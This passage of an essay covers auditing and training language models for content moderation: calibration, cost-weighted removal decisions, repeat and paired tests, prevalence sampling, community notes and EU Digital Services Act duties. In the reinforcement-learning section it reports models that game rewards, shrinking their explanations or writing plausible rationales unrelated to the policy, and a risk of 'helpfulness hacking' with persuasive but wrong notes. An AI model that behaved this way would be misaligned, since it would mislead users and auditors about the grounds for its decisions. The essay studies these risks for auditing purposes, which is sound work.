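| The author supports one party, or the other | No | No |
| The author posted the correct time that morning, or didn't | No, on election day | Yes, because the author probably lied |

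Chakrabarti and colleagues also varied the policy while keeping the posts the same. They wrote five versions of each policy, from very lenient to very strict, and often changed individual definitions too. A post that breaks one version is fine under another, so a model has to use the policy it was given and can't do well just by learning what offensive posts usually look like.

Their model, which is small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, had an F1 score of 91% on hate speech, against 87% for GPT-4o, but only 73% on harassment. F1 scores fall when a model misses violations or flags posts wrongly. This training might reduce the leniency that Barreto and colleagues found mostly persisted in Llama under a strict policy, but nobody seems to have tried it on false health claims.

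Specialised training can also make a model less flexible. Majumdar and colleagues tested a safety model on random Bluesky posts and found an F1 of 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from. The safety model still scored lower when given the platform's full policy.

### Unequal mistakes and uncertainty

Deleting a true post and missing a false one are both mistakes, but they rarely cost the same. A platform can build the difference into how it scores a model during training. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a right decision, loses 4 for a wrongful removal, loses 1 for wrongly leaving a post up, and gets 0 for passing the case to a person. If p is the chance that the post should come down, the expected scores are:

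Remove: p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

Leave up: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

On average, the model scores above zero for removing a post only when p is over 80%, and for leaving it up only when p is under 50%. Between those values, it does best by passing the case on. The platform should choose the penalties to fit the harm and the likely delay, since the cost rule required 83% certainty that the post was false in the example with a late note, and about 98% in the example with an early one.

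None of this works unless the model's confidence is calibrated, so that about 80% of the posts it rates at 80% do need removing. Liu and colleagues found that models which reason before answering tend to give ratings close to 0% or 100%, because they have already settled on an answer by the time they write the label. Such a model would make nearly the same decisions whether the platform required 83% certainty or 98%.

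They found two partial solutions. One is to ask the model several times and average the results, so that three confident votes for removal and one against come to about 75%. The benefit levelled off after about four answers. The other is to have the model make a first decision, check specific points and then decide again. On one task, with the model set so that 90% of its flags were right, it found 5% of the violations without the extra check and 59% with it.

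Passing cases to people has limits too. If a platform makes a million decisions a day and the model is unsure about 1% of them, people have 10,000 cases to review each day. On election day, a polling post that waits overnight for a reviewer has in effect stayed up. The platform therefore needs a temporary action for urgent cases, such as demoting the post until someone reviews it.

### Training with rewards

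In reinforcement learning, a model generates several answers to the same post, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Liu and colleagues at Meta found that a few hundred examples used this way often worked as well as tens of thousands used in ordinary fine-tuning.

A model learns whatever earns the reward, which may not be what the platform wanted. In one study, when the reward depended mainly on the final label, the model's explanations shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50. The researchers then added rewards for reasonable length and for sound reasoning, which another model or a person graded against a list of criteria. One model's F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.61, although the confidence intervals overlap.

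More worryingly, models that had ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning wrote plausible explanations that supported the correct label but had little basis in the policy. Auditors should check the reasons as well as the labels, because a notice to the volunteer could cite a rule that had nothing to do with the decision, and the volunteer would then appeal on the wrong grounds.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using community ratings as the reward for a model that writes notes. A second model would learn to predict how raters with different viewpoints would judge a draft. The reward would be the draft's expected helpfulness score under the bridging algorithm, calculated from those predictions. A note such as "This chart covers one city" would earn a higher reward than "More scaremongering". Human raters would still decide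 which notes to publish. X has since trained a version of Grok on what raters found helpful.

This feedback is attractive because it comes from a large and politically varied group instead of a few paid labellers. But the score rewards agreement, so the model learns to repeat mistakes that raters on both sides share and to avoid or blur truths that divide them, such as those about the 2020 election. Li and colleagues warn that a model could become very good at writing persuasive notes that are wrong, which they call "helpfulness hacking". They also expect it to settle on a bland style that offends nobody.

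One proposal is to reward drafts that try something new, and to help raters by having one AI attack a note while another defends it. That debate could expose a fake source, but it would help less when half the raters refuse to accept a well-sourced fact. A stricter approach would check accuracy first and give an inaccurate draft no reward, however popular it is.

Written feedback may also be a better guide than votes. De and colleagues studied notes that Grok drafts and people improve, and found that Grok mostly adopted factual corrections and additional context, and rarely subjective opinions about policy.

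Community ratings therefore seem useful for teaching a model how to word a rebuttal, but they are a poor way to teach it which claims are false.

### Can a written policy be enough?

Neumann and colleagues argue that moderation is much more than applying rules, because moderators also discuss hard cases, hear appeals and change their minds as a community changes. A policy prompt reduces all of this to one text, which people may then reword to suit the model. Volunteers who stop applying their own rules also lose the knowledge they need to improve them. In the neighbourhood group, a volunteer moderator might know that the parent is frightened because an older child reacted badly to a vaccine, and might reply to that fear. Neumann and colleagues add that a model can't take responsibility for a decision.

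The main reply is that a prompted model can already do better than a working moderation system. In Majumdar and colleagues' test, the best model's F1 on random posts was nearly three times that of Bluesky's own moderation, which combines software and people. The test didn't cover false claims. Showing the model earlier decisions instead of the written rules worked about as well, but cost roughly three times as much.

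Accuracy doesn't resolve the objection about responsibility, and the critics are right that a prompt alone isn't enough. But their conclusion that AI should only assist people goes too far for the polling post, because people could miss their chance to vote while it waits for human review. The company can take responsibility for what its model does if users can appeal to a person and someone measures the model's mistakes.

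### Repeat tests

The simplest audit gives a model the same post and prompt twice and checks whether the decision changes. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two small OpenAI models changed their verdicts 13.3% and 13.9% of the time when they judged the same material repeatedly. With the randomness setting at zero, the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. These are older models, but the result shows that turning the randomness off doesn't guarantee identical answers.

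Overall accuracy can hide inconsistent decisions on individual posts. *BELLS-O* (2026) ran each moderation system five times and found that accuracy barely changed, with a standard deviation of at most 0.74 percentage points. But a model that gets 15 posts in 100 wrong on every run could get a different 15 wrong each time.

The raw rate of agreement can mislead as well, because most posts are harmless and any two runs will agree about those. Suppose two runs each remove 100 of the same 1,000 posts:

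| | Second run removes | Second run leaves up |
|---|---|---|
| First run removes | 50 | 50 |
| First run leaves up | 50 | 850 |

The runs agree on 900 posts, or 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. If each run had picked its 10% at random, both would remove a post 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would leave it up 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree on 82%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

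κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

In the table, with a kappa of 0.44, 50 of the 100 authors who lost a post in the first run would have kept it in the second.

A consistent model can still be wrong. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, therefore measure agreement and correctness separately. Low agreement suggests an unclear policy or poor training. High agreement with low correctness suggests that everyone is making the same mistake. A model that consistently applied Facebook's 2021 ban on claims that Covid was man-made would have had a high kappa, a measure of agreement, even if the ban was a mistake.

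### Paired tests

Matched pairs are useful for auditing as well as training, as long as the audit uses new pairs. To test for political bias, an auditor could take 500 posts and write two versions of each that differ only in the author's party. Suppose the model removes 20 posts only in the first party's version and 10 only in the second's. If party made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 10% of the time, so the auditor should test more pairs before concluding that the model is biased. The auditor should also submit some identical pairs to measure how often the model decides differently on the same text.

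People who speak a dialect should write the dialect versions, because a model's imitation might change the meaning. To test the effect of apparent sincerity, one version of the polling post could add "Sorry if I've got this wrong, it's what the leaflet said". On election day, the moderator should remove both versions, because if it leaves up the one with the apology, liars will learn to add apologies to their posts. No public audit seems to have run this test.

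Auditors need to test the moderator with the exact instructions the platform uses. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) found that giving a model a persona systematically shifts the political positions it expresses. A model that passes a test with a neutral prompt might therefore behave differently in production.

### Measuring wrongful removals

An auditor also needs to know which decisions were right. Pinterest has specialists label a "golden set" of reference posts and ties each label to a version of the policy. Software then looks for posts unlike those already in the set, so that the set keeps covering new material. Tian and colleagues found that language models judged adult content about as well as one non-specialist reviewer but not as well as the specialists.

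For false claims, the specialists should include election officials and doctors. Each label also needs a date and a source, because a later finding can make the label wrong.

Since a golden set contains many rare and difficult posts, a model's error rate on it isn't the rate that users experience. To estimate that, the platform has to draw a random sample of its real decisions. Suppose experts review 400 removals and find that 40 were wrong. The estimated error rate is 10%, and the Wilson method, a standard way of calculating a margin of error for a percentage, gives a 95% interval of about 7.4% to 13.3%:

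(0.1048 ± 0.0298) / 1.0096

In this formula, 0.1048 is the 10% plus a small correction for sample size, 0.0298 is the margin, and dividing by 1.0096 completes the correction.

The interval is narrow enough for an overall figure but not for comparing groups. If 40 of the 400 posts were in one language and 8 of those removals were wrong, the error rate for that language would be 20%, with an interval of roughly 10% to 35%. To settle Meta employees' complaint about languages other than English, the platform would need to sample several hundred removals in each language.

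Detecting a small improvement requires an even larger sample. Suppose people get 15% of decisions wrong and a model gets 13% wrong, a relative improvement roughly equal to the one Meta reports. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, an auditor would need about 5,000 decisions by people and 5,000 by the model, or somewhat fewer if both judged the same posts.

### Sampling the posts that stay up

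An audit must check the posts a model leaves up as well as the ones it removes, because a model that never removes anything has no wrongful removals. Majumdar and colleagues selected 1,000 posts that Bluesky had not moderated but that closely resembled posts it had, and their annotators judged that 34.6% broke the rules. The share among ordinary posts is far lower, since these were chosen for their resemblance to moderated posts, but checking only removals would have missed all of these violations.

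Complaints are a poor substitute for sampling because voters who believe the wrong closing time have no reason to report it. At Pinterest, the amount of rule-breaking content people saw was only weakly related to the number of confirmed user reports, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026).

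They measure prevalence, the share of all views that go to posts breaking a given rule:

Prevalence = views of posts that break the rule / views of all posts

Suppose 1,000 posts get 100,000 views in total, and five of them give a wrong voting time. Four have 50 views each and the fifth has 9,800. The wrong posts are 0.5% of all posts but account for 10% of the views. An auditor who picked posts at random would probably miss the one with 9,800 views, which matters most.

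Pinterest's system makes a post more likely to enter the sample if it has many views or if existing software gives it a high risk score. It corrects for this when calculating the result. If one post was ten times as likely as another to be picked, each of its views counts a tenth as much. Adding the risk scores raised the share of rule-breaking posts in the sample by 6 to 11 times, so the company learned more from the same number of labels.

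A language model labels the sample, and its mistakes can swamp a rare problem. Suppose 1,000 out of a million views go to posts that break the rule. The model catches 90% of those, or 900 views. It also wrongly flags just 0.1% of the other 999,000 views, which adds 999. The measured prevalence is then 0.19%, almost double the true 0.1%. If people check a random part of the sample and so estimate both error rates, the platform can correct the result:

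(0.0019 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) ≈ 0.001

These error rates are probably higher for false claims than for adult images, and harder to estimate. The labelling model should also differ from the moderating model, or at least have better evidence, because the audit will miss any error the two share, such as the wrong closing time for the polls.

### Checking whether the rebuttal arrived

When a moderator leaves a false post up for rebuttal, it is predicting that a rebuttal will come. An outcome audit checks that prediction. For each post, the platform should record when the moderator decided, whether a note or correction appeared, how many views the post got afterwards, and whether the author fixed the mistake.

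Suppose a moderator leaves 100 posts up and each gets another 1,000 views. Eighteen eventually get a note, on average halfway through those views. The notes are present for 9,000 of the 100,000 views, or 9%. The figure would be 50% if every post got a note at the halfway point. The platform should use the real figure in the cost rule and reconsider posts that are still spreading without an answer.

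Comparing an AI note writer with people doesn't answer this question. Li and Bakker found that their AI had a larger share of its notes published than 84.7% of human writers, yet about 87% of its notes weren't published.

An audit should also check coverage. Miller and colleagues examined posts where people had succeeded in publishing a note. The largest queue for AI writers included 73.4% of those posts, but only 55.8% remained after X's own writer chose which ones to attempt. This test is useful, but it leaves out false posts where nobody got a note published.

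### Duties under the Digital Services Act

Most of these audits require data that only the platform has. The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, forces companies to disclose some of it. The Act covers posts that platforms restrict under their own rules, though it doesn't make false claims illegal.

A platform that removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, generally has to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the rule the platform applied, any use of automation and the ways to appeal. If the platform took down the volunteer's post, writing only "This post contains false voting information" would probably not be enough.

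Users of all but the smallest platforms have at least six months to appeal, free of charge, and the platform can't leave the appeal entirely to a machine. They can also go to a certified outside body, though its decision isn't binding. An appeal can restore a true post about measles, but it will usually come too late for a true post about voting hours.

Under the Act, platforms must suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but first they must consider several factors, including the person's intention if they can identify it. Most sincere errors are legal, so this rule rarely applies to them directly, but a platform could consider the same factors before issuing its own strikes.

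Platforms must also report indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy and possible error rate. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break the accuracy figures down by official EU language, pay for an independent audit every year, and give approved researchers access to some internal data. The auditors check whether the company meets its duties under the Act, but the Act sets no maximum rate of wrongful removals, so a company could pass while treating sincere errors badly.

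All but the smallest online platforms also send their statements of reasons to a public database run by the European Commission. Anyone can use it to count removals by platform and type of rule, see how many each platform describes as automated, and estimate how long posts stayed up before they were removed.

But the database doesn't include the posts, so an outsider can't tell whether a claim was false or a removal was justified. An automated decision could come from a language model or a much simpler filter. The database also omits posts that a moderator left alone, and a community note that doesn't restrict a post needs no statement. The database therefore can't show whether a platform chose correctly between removal and rebuttal.

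### What the Oversight Board and civil society want

Aswad and colleagues asked Meta for regular audits of how its models actually perform, with people using the results to retrain them. They also want the company to explain how it aligns the models with human rights standards and to publish test results for different cultures and conflict zones. They accept that AI may improve moderation.

In *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, Wisniak (2025) argues that platforms shouldn't rely on language models to decide what people may say. She argues that the law should require human oversight, published accuracy rates and assessments of the effect on human rights before a system launches. She would rather have models sort simple cases, offer second opinions and explain the rules to users. Her approach would be safer for disputed claims about vaccines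 or crime, but requiring human approval by law could leave a wrong poll closing time online until voting had ended.

Wisniak also warns of an "algorithmic monoculture", in which many platforms build on the same few models and so make the same mistakes. Someone who loses a post on one platform can usually publish it on another, but if both use the same model, the second may well delete it too. She recommends that platforms use more than one model. They could also run the same paired tests on each model and have a person review the posts on which the models disagree.
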